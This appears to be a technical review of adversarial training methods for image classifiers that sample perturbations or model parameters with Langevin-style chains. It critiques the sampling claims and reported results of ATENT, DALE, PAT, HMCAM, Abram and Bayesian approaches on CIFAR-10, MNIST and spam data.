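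Because the noise is inside the sign function, every pixel moves by exactly η before projection, and the noise can only reverse its direction. Let g be a pixel's component of ∇log L and let b = √(2ητ). The pixel moves against the gradient with probability ½ · exp(−|g|/b). If |g| is much larger than b, this rarely happens, and the pixel almost always moves as it would in PGD. At τ = 0 it always does, because L is positive, so the gradients of log L and L have the same signs.

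If |g| is much smaller than b, each step moves a pixel by ηg/b on average, with a variance close to η². A Langevin chain whose steps have this mean and variance samples a density proportional to L raised to the power 2/(ηb). For a step size of 0.01 and τ = 1, b is 0.14 and the exponent is about 1,400, whereas DALE's stated density has an exponent of 1. An exponent of 1 would require b to be 2/η, or 200. The sampler therefore concentrates on high losses far more strongly than the stated density does. This could explain how DALE finds harmful perturbations even though exact samples from its stated density would be little more harmful than random noise.

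These calculations describe long-run behavior, but DALE's chains are short. Robey tests versions with one, two and three steps. After three steps from x, a pixel that has not reached its limit can have moved only by η or 3η in either direction, so it has four possible positions.

Robey and colleagues also projected the perturbations that DALE produced on MNIST onto the two directions in which the training images vary most, and did the same for PGD and a one-step attack. They found that DALE's perturbations varied less along the second direction than those of the other attacks, and took this as a sign that DALE finds stronger perturbations. This is weak evidence, because two directions out of 784 leave out most of each perturbation, and the classifier need not be fragile in directions where the images vary a lot.

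### Starting from a random image

The attack in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, by Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, starts from an image of uniform random noise that has nothing to do with x. Each iteration has two halves:

x' ← Π( x' + σz )

x' ← Π( x' + η · clip( ∇[ c₂L − c₁‖x' − x‖² ] ) )

Here z is Gaussian, clip limits each gradient component to between −1 and 1, and Π keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. The method has no hard limit on the distance between x' and x, such as a maximum of ε, so it relies on the quadratic pull to bring x' close to x.

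With their settings, the pull removes 18% of the remaining distance at each step, which effectively erases the initial noise after 100 steps. If the penalised loss has a single peak, every chain ends near it. If there are several peaks, the starting image largely determines which one the chain reaches, because the noise is too weak to move x' between them. A Langevin step with η = 0.3 at temperature 1 would need noise with a standard deviation of 0.77, but σ is 0.001, which puts the temperature at about two millionths. The expected time to cross a dip between two peaks grows exponentially with the dip's depth divided by the temperature, so in practice a chain cannot cross even a dip of 0.001. Any variety in the perturbations comes mostly from the random starts, as with PGD restarts from several points.

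As in ATENT, the weak noise is necessary, because exact samples at temperature 1 would look much like random static. At that temperature, the Gaussian distance density used by Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir has a standard deviation of 1.29 per pixel before truncation, which is wider than the whole range of pixel values. They assume exact sampling in their theory of the training update, so their theoretical results describe an idealised algorithm. The order of the noise and the gradient move within each step has a smaller effect. The gradient move comes last and removes some of the noise just added, which reduces the variance of the final x' by about a third when the only force is the pull toward the original input.

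### Exact gradients

Jagatap and colleagues call their sampler SGLD because it processes inputs in minibatches. They suggest that updating each perturbed input using every batch in the dataset would give a better estimate, but find that the input's own batch is enough. For a fixed model, the other batches would add nothing, because the loss at x' does not depend on them. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir similarly observe that the total score for a batch is a sum with one term per image, so each image's chain runs independently.

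The method is therefore plain Langevin sampling with an exact gradient. In training mode, batch normalisation can link the chains because it rescales a network's activations using statistics from the whole batch, but the gradient is still exact for the batch as a whole. The gradient becomes random if the model is random, for instance if dropout switches off a new set of units at each step or the attacker draws a new θ from a collection of sampled models. SGLD is then an accurate name for the method, and the chain targets a density based on the average loss over those models.

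### A Langevin step beside a PGD step

| Method | Start | Direction of the step | Noise | How x' stays near x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Random point in S(x) | Sign of the loss gradient | None | Projection at every step |
| ATENT, ℓ2 | Near x | Loss gradient plus pull | Gaussian, scaled down | Pull |
| ATENT, ℓ∞ | Near x | Loss gradient | Gaussian, scaled down | Clipping in the last step |
| DALE | x | Sign of the log-loss gradient plus noise | Laplace, inside the sign | Projection at every step |
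| Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir | Uniform random image | Clipped gradient of the loss minus the distance penalty | Gaussian, before the gradient step | Pull |

Adding noise makes it harder to reach the highest loss in a fixed number of steps. Jagatap and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network they had trained with ATENT's ℓ∞ sampler and with PGD, using 20 steps for each. At ε = 8/255, the network classified 59.7% of images correctly under ATENT's attack and 57.2% under PGD. At ε = 12/255, it classified 47.5% and 39.4% correctly. They describe the two attacks as similar in strength, which is fair for small perturbations but not for the largest ones.

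Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, compare PGD with a different Langevin chain, one that generates images from a classifier. A classifier computes a score f_k for each class k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss for the true class y is

L = log Σ exp(f_k) − f_y

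An energy-based model treats the sum Σ exp(f_k) as an unnormalised density over images. A Langevin chain samples from this density by starting from random noise, then repeatedly following the gradient of log Σ exp(f_k) and adding noise. PGD follows the same gradient but also subtracts the gradient of f_y, which pushes x' away from its true class. PGD starts at a real image, adds no noise and stays in a small ball around that image. This comparison leaves out PGD's signs and projection. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that PGD acts as a biased sampler of the classifier's own image density, and use this to explain why adversarially trained classifiers can generate realistic images.

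This image density differs from the Gibbs density that an attacker would sample. At temperature 1, the Gibbs density is proportional to exp(L), which is one divided by the classifier's probability for the true label. Suppose a two-class model gives one image a score of 5 for the true class and 2 for the other, and gives a second image the reverse scores. Both images have the same density under the energy-based model, because the sum is the same. The Gibbs density is about 20 times as high for the second image, which the model misclassifies. A chain that samples the image density moves towards images that are typical under the model. Defences such as MALADE use Langevin steps in a similar way to clean inputs at test time.

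Wang, Wang and colleagues also report that adversarial training is generally more stable than training an energy-based model on Langevin samples. Their comparison supports using PGD as a practical substitute for a sampler but does not show that PGD's end points follow any particular density.

### Attacks with momentum

A Langevin chain draws new noise at every step, so it tends to retrace its path. In Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which Rice and colleagues use to estimate robustness, the momentum v keeps x' moving in roughly the same direction for several steps. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples the stated density because it draws a random momentum at the start of each path and applies a correct acceptance test.

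Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning*, adapt this idea in an attack called HMCAM. It starts at x with zero momentum and repeats two updates:

v ← 0.95v + 0.05∇L

x' ← Π( x' + h · sign(v) )

Each pixel has its own step size h, which is smaller where past gradients have been large and never exceeds the perturbation limit. After a fixed number of updates, an acceptance test determines whether the chain keeps the new point. The momentum then resets to zero and the next path begins. A single run returns a sequence of perturbed inputs.

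Wang, Li and colleagues present the sequence as samples from a distribution of adversarial examples, but the algorithm does not sample their stated density. That density is proportional to the probability of the true label, so it is higher for inputs that the model classifies correctly, whereas the updates and the printed acceptance test both favour a higher loss. Reversing the sign would resolve that conflict, but HMCAM also starts each path with zero momentum instead of drawing it at random, so the path from any given point is always the same. After a rejection, the chain proposes the same point again, so randomness affects only how long it stays at a point before moving on.

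The same objection applies to the claim that PGD is a special case of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. One can write a PGD step in that form by setting the momentum equal to the current gradient, but the momentum is then a function of the position, with no random draw and no acceptance test. Wang, Li and colleagues recognise the momentum's dependence on position as a problem and propose accumulated momentum to fix it, but accumulating past gradients does not make the momentum random.

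HMCAM may still be a good attack. On CIFAR-10, Wang, Li and colleagues report much higher success rates with fewer iterations when the attacker cannot see the model's parameters, and similar rates when the attacker can. They also report that it beat PGD with momentum against the winning defence from a 2018 competition, and fooled commercial image-recognition services from Clarifai, Amazon and Microsoft. These results show that momentum and adaptive steps help an attack transfer between models, whether or not the points follow a known density.

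Running a long chain for every input is slow, so contrastive adversarial training uses short chains. It adapts contrastive divergence, an older technique for energy-based models that starts a chain at the training data and runs it for only a few steps. This makes training faster but introduces bias, because the sampler doesn't reach its long-run distribution.

### An attack that runs alongside training

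Abram, the method of Ding and colleagues, avoids restarting the chain. It keeps several particles for each training input x, each a perturbed copy inside the ball around x. In continuous time, every particle follows Langevin dynamics for the density p_τ and reflects off the boundary of the ball. At the same time, the parameters θ move down the gradient of the average loss, which is estimated from the current particles. If θ changes slowly enough, the particles can track the changing density without restarting after every update.

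Abram also includes the covariance term that ordinary training on samples leaves out. With M particles whose losses are L₁ to L_M and average L̄, the estimated gradient gives particle i the weight

(1/M) · [ 1 + (Lᵢ − L̄)/τ ]

If two particles have losses of 1 and 3 and τ = 1, their weights are 0 and 1, so the model trains only on the particle with the higher loss. If the losses are 1 and 5, the weights are −0.5 and 1.5, and the step pushes up the loss on the lower-loss particle. The estimate is correct for an objective in which θ also affects which perturbations are likely, but at low temperatures a few particles can produce very large positive and negative weights.

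Ding and colleagues prove that, as the number of particles grows, Abram approaches a McKean–Vlasov process, in which the motion depends on the whole probability distribution of the particles instead of a finite set. They give assumptions under which this process finds the minimiser of the average loss under p_τ. The parameters receive no noise, so they can stop at any point where the gradient vanishes. The guarantee therefore needs a loss whose gradient vanishes only at the minimiser, which one cannot assume for a neural network.

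Ding and colleagues give two ways to turn the continuous process into an algorithm. Their benchmark experiments with deep networks led them to judge Abram suitable for adversarial training. Keeping every particle throughout training takes a lot of memory. Ten particles for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would alone occupy about 6 gigabytes at standard precision. Creating new particles for each minibatch would avoid this storage, but the chains would again have only a few steps to approach their density.

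## What training on sampled perturbations achieves

ATENT, DALE and probabilistic adversarial training (PAT, by Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir) all sample the perturbations and fit a single set of parameters by ordinary gradient descent. ATENT and DALE aim for worst-case accuracy. ATENT roughly ties with well-tuned PGD training, and DALE gains a few points. PAT aims for probabilistic robustness and improves it by between a fraction of a point and a few points over the best alternatives, but loses much more in worst-case accuracy. These gains are hard to attribute to random sampling, because the noise in ATENT and PAT is very weak and DALE also changes the training objective.

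### ATENT and early stopping

Jagatap and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10, a convolutional network with about 48 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 with ATENT's ℓ∞ sampler and ten steps per perturbation. They compared it with PGD training and two related methods, TRADES and MART. TRADES trains on clean inputs and adds a penalty when the predictions change under attack. MART uses a similar penalty but gives more weight to inputs the model misclassifies. The table shows the percentage of test images each network classified correctly, with attacks limited to 8/255 per pixel.

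| Attack | PGD training | PGD training, early stopping | TRADES | MART | ATENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.30 | – | 84.92 | 84.17 | 85.67 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 47.04 | 56.80 | 56.61 | 57.39 | 57.23 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 49.27 | – | 62.67 | 54.53 | 62.34 |
| DeepFool | – | – | 58.15 | 55.89 | 57.21 |

Under PGD attack, ATENT beats early-stopped PGD training by 0.43 points and TRADES by 0.62, but trails MART by 0.16. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the lead over early-stopped PGD training is 43 images. The sampling error of each accuracy near 57% is about half a point, not counting variation between training runs.

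In long adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls as the network overfits. Early stopping, near that peak, added almost 10 points to the accuracy of PGD training, over 20 times ATENT's lead. Jagatap and colleagues also searched for ATENT's best stopping point, and reported its accuracy at the epoch where it peaked on the test set. This biases the figure upwards, possibly by as much as the lead itself. They repeated the comparison unchanged in the 2022 journal version.

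The Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks look for the smallest change that flips the label. ATENT was more accurate under the Carlini–Wagner attack than under PGD, but MART's accuracy fell to 54.53% under Carlini–Wagner. When each method is judged by the most damaging of the three attacks, ATENT is slightly ahead of TRADES and nearly 3 points ahead of MART. Jagatap and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that has since become the standard test.

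The comparison is also weak evidence about the effect of random sampling. With the CIFAR-10 settings, the noise accumulated over ten steps has a standard deviation of about 0.0004 per pixel, roughly 1% of the allowed change. ATENT's perturbations differ from PGD's mainly because the sampler uses the size of the gradient as well as its sign, and clips only at the end.

ATENT does better against ℓ2 attacks, to which its quadratic penalty is well suited. On MNIST, with an ℓ2 limit of 2, a small network trained with ATENT classified 77.21% of images correctly under 40-step PGD, compared with 76.08% for TRADES and 72.94% for PGD training. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 1, ATENT reached 47.38% with a ResNet-20, while PGD training reached 46.11% with the larger WideResNet-28-4. With a limit of 0.5, PGD training did better, reaching 66.69% compared with 65.12% for ATENT.

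In one set of experiments, Jagatap and colleagues raised the noise to a substantial level, with a standard deviation of 0.12 per pixel in each step. They tested the result with randomised smoothing, in which the classifier takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input. Smoothing can certify an image, which means guaranteeing that no perturbation within a given distance changes the vote. ATENT did worse than TRADES on certified accuracy, which does not depend on the attacker's skill, scoring 55.4% against 58.1% at a Euclidean distance of 0.435 with the same ResNet-20 architecture. It did better under a PGD attack of the same size, with 64.5% against 61.0%.

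### DALE and the weight on clean inputs

DALE combines sampled perturbations with a limit on the clean loss. Each parameter step lowers the sum of the loss on the perturbed input x' and ν times the loss on the clean input x. After each pass through the data, ν rises if the average clean loss exceeds a chosen limit ρ and otherwise falls, but not below zero. A small ρ therefore favours clean accuracy.

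Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20-step PGD at 8/255. The last two rows come from an ablation with a fixed ν.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.8 | 48.1 |
| TRADES | 80.7 | 49.6 |
| MART | 78.9 | 49.8 |
| DALE, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0 | 48.4 |
| DALE, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0 | 50.1 |
| DALE, ρ = 1.0 | 82.1 | 51.7 |
| DALE, fixed ν = 0.1 | 86.4 | 49.5 |
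| DALE, fixed ν = 1.0 | 84.5 | 45.8 |

At ρ = 0.8, DALE beats all three baselines on both measures. Raising ρ to 1.0 increases its accuracy under attack by another 1.6 points but lowers its accuracy on clean images by 2.9 points. Robey reports the same trade-off for the larger ResNet-50. The gains are smaller on MNIST, where DALE at ρ = 1.0 has 94.5% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 94.0% for TRADES and 93.1% for PGD training.

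With a fixed ν, DALE no longer beats TRADES or MART under attack, and Robey and colleagues conclude that its robustness relies on the adaptive weight. The fixed-weight networks are still more accurate on clean images. At ν = 0.1, DALE's accuracy is within 0.1 points of TRADES under attack and 5.7 points higher on clean images.

The ablation also has an interpretation more favourable to the sampler. A clean loss of 1.0 is easy to reach, since a model has that loss when it gives the true label a probability of only 37%. With ρ = 1.0, ν probably drops to zero early and stays there, so the model then trains only on sampled perturbations. The ablation has no row for ν = 0, but accuracy under attack rises as the fixed ν shrinks, so the adaptive weight may help mainly because it falls to zero. In that case the fair comparison is with plain PGD training, and the sampler gains 3.6 points of accuracy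 under attack but loses 1.7 points of clean accuracy.

This case for sampling has several weaknesses. Neither comparison combined the adaptive weight with ordinary PGD perturbations, so the contribution of the noise remains unknown. The only attacks used were one-step and multi-step PGD. Oddly, a larger weight on clean inputs lowered clean accuracy in the ablation, from 86.4% at ν = 0.1 to 84.5% at ν = 1.0. If that drop is chance variation between training runs, differences of a point or two elsewhere in the table may be chance as well.

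### The bound behind PAT

PAT's lower bound on probabilistic robustness follows from Markov's inequality. If the model misclassifies a fraction f of the noisy copies of x, each with a loss of at least m, the average loss is at least f · m, so f is at most the average loss divided by m.

The bound is correct but loose. With m at its minimum of 0.69, it gives no information once the average loss reaches 0.69. Raising a lower bound also does not necessarily raise the quantity it bounds, so the claim that PAT is "theoretically guaranteed" to improve probabilistic robustness is too strong. Finally, the bound holds for the distance density used in training, which is much wider than the test noise (scale 0.1 to 0.2).

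Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir write the quantity to maximise as

KL( distance density ‖ victim density ) − log Z

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and Z is the normalising constant of the victim density. They interpret the first term as pushing the two densities apart, and the second as a penalty on vulnerability across the whole space of images. But log Z cancels against the same term inside the divergence, so the objective has no separate term for vulnerability elsewhere.

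### Weights that undo the sampling

To maximise the bound, PAT needs the gradient of the average loss under the distance density. But it draws perturbations from the product of that density and exp(c₂L), which favours high losses. To correct for this, PAT gives each draw an importance weight proportional to exp(−c₂L), so oversampled perturbations count for less.

In the five-perturbation example, with losses from 0.2 to 4 and c₂ = 1, the perturbation with loss 4 makes up 80.8% of the draws, and each of those draws has a weight of 0.018. The perturbation with loss 0.2 makes up 1.8% of the draws, each with a weight of 0.82. For all five perturbations, the share of draws times the weight is about 0.015. They therefore count equally after weighting, and the average loss is 1.54, the same as for random noise.

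Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir prove in general that, with many perturbations per image, the weighted gradient converges to the gradient of the average loss under the distance density. But that density is a Gaussian around x, truncated to valid pixel values, which one can sample directly. With exact weights, PAT is therefore a more complicated way to train on Gaussian noise. Importance sampling could still help if rare, high-loss perturbations dominated the average gradient, because random draws would mostly miss them. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir do not test whether this happens, and the computation used for one 100-step chain would be enough to train on many noisy copies.

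The algorithm that produced the results uses different weights. It draws one perturbation per image and normalises the weights across a batch of 256 images, so each image is weighted relative to the others in the batch. Using exp(−c₂L) would give almost no weight to the images on which the model does worst. The correct weight for each image includes another factor that would compensate for this, but computing it requires an integral over all perturbations of that image. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir omit the factor and replace c₂ = 0.42 in the weights with a smoothing factor β = 0.001.

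This small number changes the objective. The weights are now exp(−0.001 · L), so an image with a loss of 10 counts only 1% less than an image with a loss of 0. Sampling still favours high losses, and almost nothing corrects for it. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir work out the limit in an appendix. Apart from a slight reweighting of the images, the gradient is that of

(1/λ) · log( average of exp(λL) under the distance density ), with λ = c₂ − β

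which is the soft maximum from the discussion of Gibbs densities, at a temperature of 1/0.419, or about 2.4. In the five-perturbation example, this soft maximum is 1.99, both with β = 0.001 and with no weights at all, whereas exact weights would give 1.54. Since the soft maximum is never below the average, using it in the bound on probabilistic robustness leaves the bound valid but looser.

In practice, PAT is close to adversarial training with a quadratic penalty on distance, because the chain ends near a peak of the penalised loss instead of sampling exactly.

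### PAT's results

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir trained ResNet-18 and WideResNet-50-2 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They estimated probabilistic robustness from 100 random perturbations per image, and worst-case accuracy from 20-step PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks at 8/255. The ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 include two more baselines: CLP, which penalises differences between the model's raw scores, and AT-PR, which searches for a perturbation surrounded by as many other harmful ones as possible.

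| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Probabilistic robustness, scale 0.1 | Probabilistic robustness, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75 | 0.00 | 49.82 | 16.36 |
| PGD | 82.00 | 45.80 | 95.26 | 77.03 |
| CLP | 83.23 | 44.11 | 95.37 | 78.77 |
| TRADES | 79.62 | 48.78 | 94.33 | 77.33 |
| MART | 78.56 | 51.30 | 94.26 | 78.29 |
| AT-PR | 80.33 | 40.58 | 95.25 | 78.22 |
| PAT | 82.44 | 32.53 | 95.53 | 80.62 |

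At scale 0.2, PAT's probabilistic robustness is 3.6 points higher than that of PGD training, but its accuracy under PGD attack is 13.3 points lower. PAT has the highest probabilistic robustness on both datasets, with both networks and at every noise scale, though its margin over the best baseline is often small. At scale 0.1 the margins range from 0.12 to 0.32 points. At scale 0.2 they range from 0.26 points, for CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-50-2, to 3.5 points, for CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. In the CIFAR-10 case, MART almost matches PAT's probabilistic robustness and has 46.8% accuracy under PGD attack, compared with PAT's 31.9%, although its clean accuracy is 8 points lower.

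PAT classifies 82.4% of clean images correctly, yet its probabilistic robustness at scale 0.1 is 95.5%. Mild noise would hardly correct so many mistakes, so the measure presumably either excludes images that the model gets wrong without noise or counts how often the prediction stays the same. If it excludes them, multiplying by clean accuracy gives a rough overall accuracy under noise. At scale 0.2, this is 66.5% for PAT, 65.6% for CLP and 63.2% for PGD training. PAT still leads, but its lead over CLP is less than one percentage point.

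Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir attribute part of the gain to the weights, on the basis of an ablation that removes them. At scale 0.2, probabilistic robustness was:

| Dataset and network | With weights | Without weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 80.62 | 79.81 | +0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-50-2 | 82.19 | 79.25 | +2.94 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 59.78 | 59.83 | −0.05 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-50-2 | 67.12 | 63.98 | +3.14 |

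With β = 0.001, one would expect no difference, as in the third row. Weights that vary by about 1% are unlikely to cause a 3-point gain. Chance variation between training runs is a simpler explanation, and the paper gives each result as a single figure without error bars.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir also added the weights to training with one-step attacks. Accuracy under PGD rose from 0.00% to 42.63% for CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-50-2 but stayed near zero for the other three combinations of dataset and model. One-step training is known to collapse in some runs and not in others, so the rise could be due to chance. Adding the weights to PGD training raised probabilistic robustness at scale 0.2 for three combinations and lowered it for the fourth, CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, from 77.03% to 75.97%.

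### Why noise and attacks can rank models differently

PAT's low accuracy under PGD may come partly from how its training perturbations are spread across pixels. Its chain settles where the pull towards x balances the gradient of the loss, at x' − x = 0.7∇L. Pixels that affect the loss more therefore move further, as in an ℓ2 attack. The test attack can move every pixel by the full 8/255, and the baselines trained on this kind of attack.

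Gaussian noise is also closer to the ℓ2 setting. Suppose the model's decision boundary is flat and lies at a Euclidean distance of 0.4 from x. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 per pixel crosses it with a probability of 2.3%, whichever way the boundary faces. But the change per pixel that an attacker needs depends on the direction. If only one of CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values matters, the attacker must change it by 0.4, which is far above the limit of 0.031. If all of them matter equally, changing each by 0.007 is enough. Two models can therefore have the same probabilistic robustness even though the PGD attack succeeds against only one of them.

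The comparison does not include PGD training with a Euclidean limit, a natural baseline that might reproduce much of PAT's gain without any sampling. It also leaves out a network trained on plain Gaussian noise, although the theory with exact weights amounts to noise training.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests training on uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise. The benchmark covers 229 models, seven datasets and 13 training methods. It shares two authors with PAT but predates it. In most cases, ordinary adversarial training beat the methods designed for probabilistic robustness on both worst-case accuracy and probabilistic robustness, with little or no extra computation. The specialised methods kept higher clean accuracy and had a smaller gap between training and test performance. These results make PGD training a strong baseline even for a user who cares only about random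 noise.

Rice and colleagues measured a lower average loss under random perturbations after noise training than after PGD training, which seems to conflict with the finding. But a lower loss does not imply higher accuracy. Adversarially trained models tend to be less confident, which raises their loss on inputs they classify correctly.

### The current level of worst-case accuracy

Other methods have achieved much better worst-case results than ATENT, DALE and PAT. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 with AutoAttack. In May 2026, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a third-party tracker, gave the highest RobustBench accuracy as 71.1%, for a 2023 model by Peng and colleagues. The tracker listed only two other models, at 70.7% and 66.1%, so the actual record may be higher.

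The accuracies for ATENT (57.2%), DALE (51.7%) and PAT (32.5%) were measured under 20-step PGD and would probably be lower under AutoAttack. However, the gap between these methods and the leaders doesn't measure the effect of sampling. The two highest entries use WideResNet-70-16 networks and tens of millions of synthetic training images, while the figures for DALE and PAT come from ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

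## Sampling model parameters during adversarial training

Running SGLD on θ during adversarial training produces a collection of parameter vectors, whereas ATENT, DALE and PAT each produce only one. Each step attacks a batch of inputs using the current θ, then makes the usual SGLD update with the perturbed inputs in place of the clean ones.

The trainer discards the early part of the chain, called the burn-in, because it still reflects the starting point. It then saves θ at intervals, since neighbouring points are nearly identical. It can instead run M particles in parallel and keep the last point of each. Particles with different random starts can settle in separate regions that a single chain would rarely move between, but each particle needs its own burn-in.

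Each saved network computes class probabilities for an input, and the prediction is the average of these probabilities. Averaging the parameter vectors instead would not work. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves a network's output unchanged, but averaging the original and swapped parameters makes the two units identical, which changes the output.

A WideResNet-34-10 takes up about 190 megabytes at standard precision, so saving 20 copies requires almost 4 gigabytes. In *Adversarial Distillation of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Wang, Vicol and colleagues (2018) avoid this by training a generative network on the SGLD samples to produce new parameter vectors on demand. They report no loss of performance in anomaly detection, active learning or defence against adversarial attacks.

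When there is more than one model, the attack on each particle can use either that particle's own θ or another particle's. Using its own θ represents an attacker who knows exactly which network is in use, while using another particle's represents an attacker who knows only the distribution.

### Two uncertainties

In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks. A Bayesian Approach* (2020), Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues sample both the perturbations and the parameters. They start from adversarial risk analysis, in which a defender treats the attacker as a decision-maker and puts probability distributions on whatever the defender does not know, such as the attacker's aims and knowledge. Game-theoretic models of attacks on classifiers usually assume common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and information, but the operator of a spam filter does not know this about spammers.

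The direct way to use these distributions is at prediction time, when the classifier considers every original input that an attacker could have turned into the one it received. This quickly becomes impossible. *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Gallego Alcalá, 2021), a doctoral thesis by one of the 2020 paper's authors, gives a spam example with 54 word features. If an attacker may change any of them, each email has 2⁵⁴ possible originals, or about 18 million billion. The scalable version therefore models the attacker during training, and it separates two uncertainties.

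The defender is uncertain about the attack. To represent this, the defender generates perturbations with noisy gradient steps:

x' ← x' + η · sign(∇L) + √(2η) · z

The step size η can be drawn from a Beta distribution rescaled to a plausible range, and the number of steps K from a Poisson distribution. With a Poisson mean of 3, for example, K is zero for about 5% of inputs, which then stay clean. A coin toss can also decide between two types of attack. The perturbations therefore come from a mixture of weak and strong attacks instead of a density with one temperature.

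Unlike DALE, the printed formula adds the noise outside the sign function. At η = 0.01 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.14 per pixel, 14 times the gradient step, so a short chain following the formula moves mostly at random. The formula also has no projection to keep x' near x. Even with many very small steps, taking the sign would change the long-run density, as in the earlier one-dimensional example.

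The attacker, in turn, is uncertain about the model. The defender represents this uncertainty by sampling the model's parameters with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), so the attacks target a distribution of networks. Training uses equal proportions of clean and attacked inputs.

The complete algorithm keeps M particles. In each round it samples a perturbed input for each particle, then gives each particle one SGLD step. At the end it averages the particles' predicted probabilities. The thesis's pseudocode does not specify which particle's parameters the attack uses. If each particle is attacked using its own θ, the attacker knows the model exactly in every update, and the second uncertainty appears only as a spread across particles. Taking the attack's θ from a different particle would match the stated motivation better.

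The printed SGLD update also lacks the factor N/n, the dataset size divided by the batch size. Gallego Alcalá argues that replacing the full dataset with one example or a minibatch gives an unbiased gradient, but this is true only after rescaling by that factor. With 50,000 images and batches of 32, the missing factor is about 1,560, so the sampled distribution would be much wider than the posterior.

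### Tests on spam and handwritten digits

The spam test in the thesis isolates the parameter sampling better than the image test does. Word counts are discrete, so the defence could not use Langevin steps on the inputs and relied only on the attacker's uncertainty about θ. It averaged the predictions of five SGLD samples. Before any attack, a logistic regression was 93.1% accurate and a neural network with two hidden layers was 93.7% accurate. With the defence, their accuracies on attacked emails were 94.6% and 96.0%.

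The defended models thus did better on attacked emails than the undefended models did on clean ones. Gallego Alcalá suggests that the adversary has a regularising effect. Another possibility is that, because the attacker alters only spam, a model trained on attacked emails could learn that the alterations indicate spam. A comparison with a single network trained on the same attacked emails would show how much the sampling contributes, but the thesis doesn't include one.

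The image test used MNIST and a two-layer network that classified 99% of clean digits correctly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single large PGD step, reduced its accuracy to around 50% at the highest strength tested. Gallego Alcalá tested the network against FGSM and PGD with no defence, with ordinary adversarial training, and with the method that samples both perturbations and model parameters. The sampling method was the most accurate against both attacks, and its advantage grew with attack strength.

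Gallego and colleagues also report an energy gap for each defence. This measure treats the classifier as an energy-based model, in which low energy means high density, and compares the energies of clean and attacked images. The gap was 2.204 for the undefended network, 1.763 after adversarial training and 0.070 with their method, so the attack hardly changes how typical an image is under their model. This is consistent with the accuracy curves but can't replace them, because a network that gave every image the same scores would have a gap of zero.

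It is unclear whether the tested network used Langevin sampling. The algorithm calls for SGLD, but the 2020 paper and the 2021 thesis both describe the training as stochastic gradient descent with momentum. The thesis gives a momentum of 0.5, a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 32 and five passes through 50,000 images. If α = 0.01 in the printed SGLD update, each weight receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.14 at every step. That is about four times the usual initial size of a weight in a layer with 784 inputs, so the noise would overwhelm the weights. If 0.01 is instead the learning rate for the average loss in a correctly scaled update, α is 0.0000002 and the noise is only about 0.0006 per step. Brosse and colleagues found that SGLD behaves much like plain stochastic gradient descent in that case. Either way, the MNIST result is poor evidence for posterior sampling. It could come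 from the random perturbations, the mixture of clean and attacked inputs, or the averaging of several networks, and the test does not separate these effects.

### When the data depend on the parameters

To show that the chain samples a posterior, Gallego Alcalá treats the mixture of clean and attacked inputs as a dataset and applies the standard argument for SGLD. That argument requires a fixed dataset, but the attacked half here depends on θ, so the target posterior changes whenever the chain updates θ.

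Ye and Zhu (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Learning*, handle this dependence differently, by treating the perturbed dataset D' as a random quantity alongside θ. Their motivation is that training on a single worst case ignores attackers who go beyond the limits assumed in training. As seunghan96's summary, *Bayesian Adversarial Learning (NeurIPS 2018)*, sets out, the method uses two conditional densities. With D for the clean data and c for the weight on the cost of a change, they are

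p(D' | θ, D) ∝ exp( L(D'; θ) − c · cost(D', D) )

p(θ | D') ∝ exp( −L(D'; θ) ) · p(θ)

The cost is the squared distance between each perturbed input and its original. The data generator is therefore more likely to draw perturbations that have a high loss and stay near the clean data. The learner is more likely to draw parameters that have a low loss on the generated data. The algorithm alternates between drawing D' given θ and drawing θ given D'. In practice it uses SGLD on minibatches of inputs, and Langevin steps with an adaptive step size for each parameter. After a burn-in, it collects parameter vectors and averages their predictions.

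Gibbs sampling, a standard way to sample from a joint distribution, alternates between conditional densities. Both conditionals must belong to the same joint distribution, and here they do not. To see the conflict, suppose there are two models, A and B, and two perturbations, a and b. Perturbation a fools only model A, and b fools only model B. The loss is log 9, about 2.2, if the perturbation fools the model and 0 otherwise. Neither the prior nor the cost favours any option.

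Under the learner's density, model B has probability 9/10 given perturbation a, because exp(0) is nine times exp(−log 9), and model A has probability 9/10 given b. In a joint distribution with these conditionals, the perturbation would fool the model 10% of the time. Under the generator's density, the perturbation that fools the model has probability 9/10 given either model, so the rate would have to be 90%. Therefore, no joint distribution can have both sets of conditionals.

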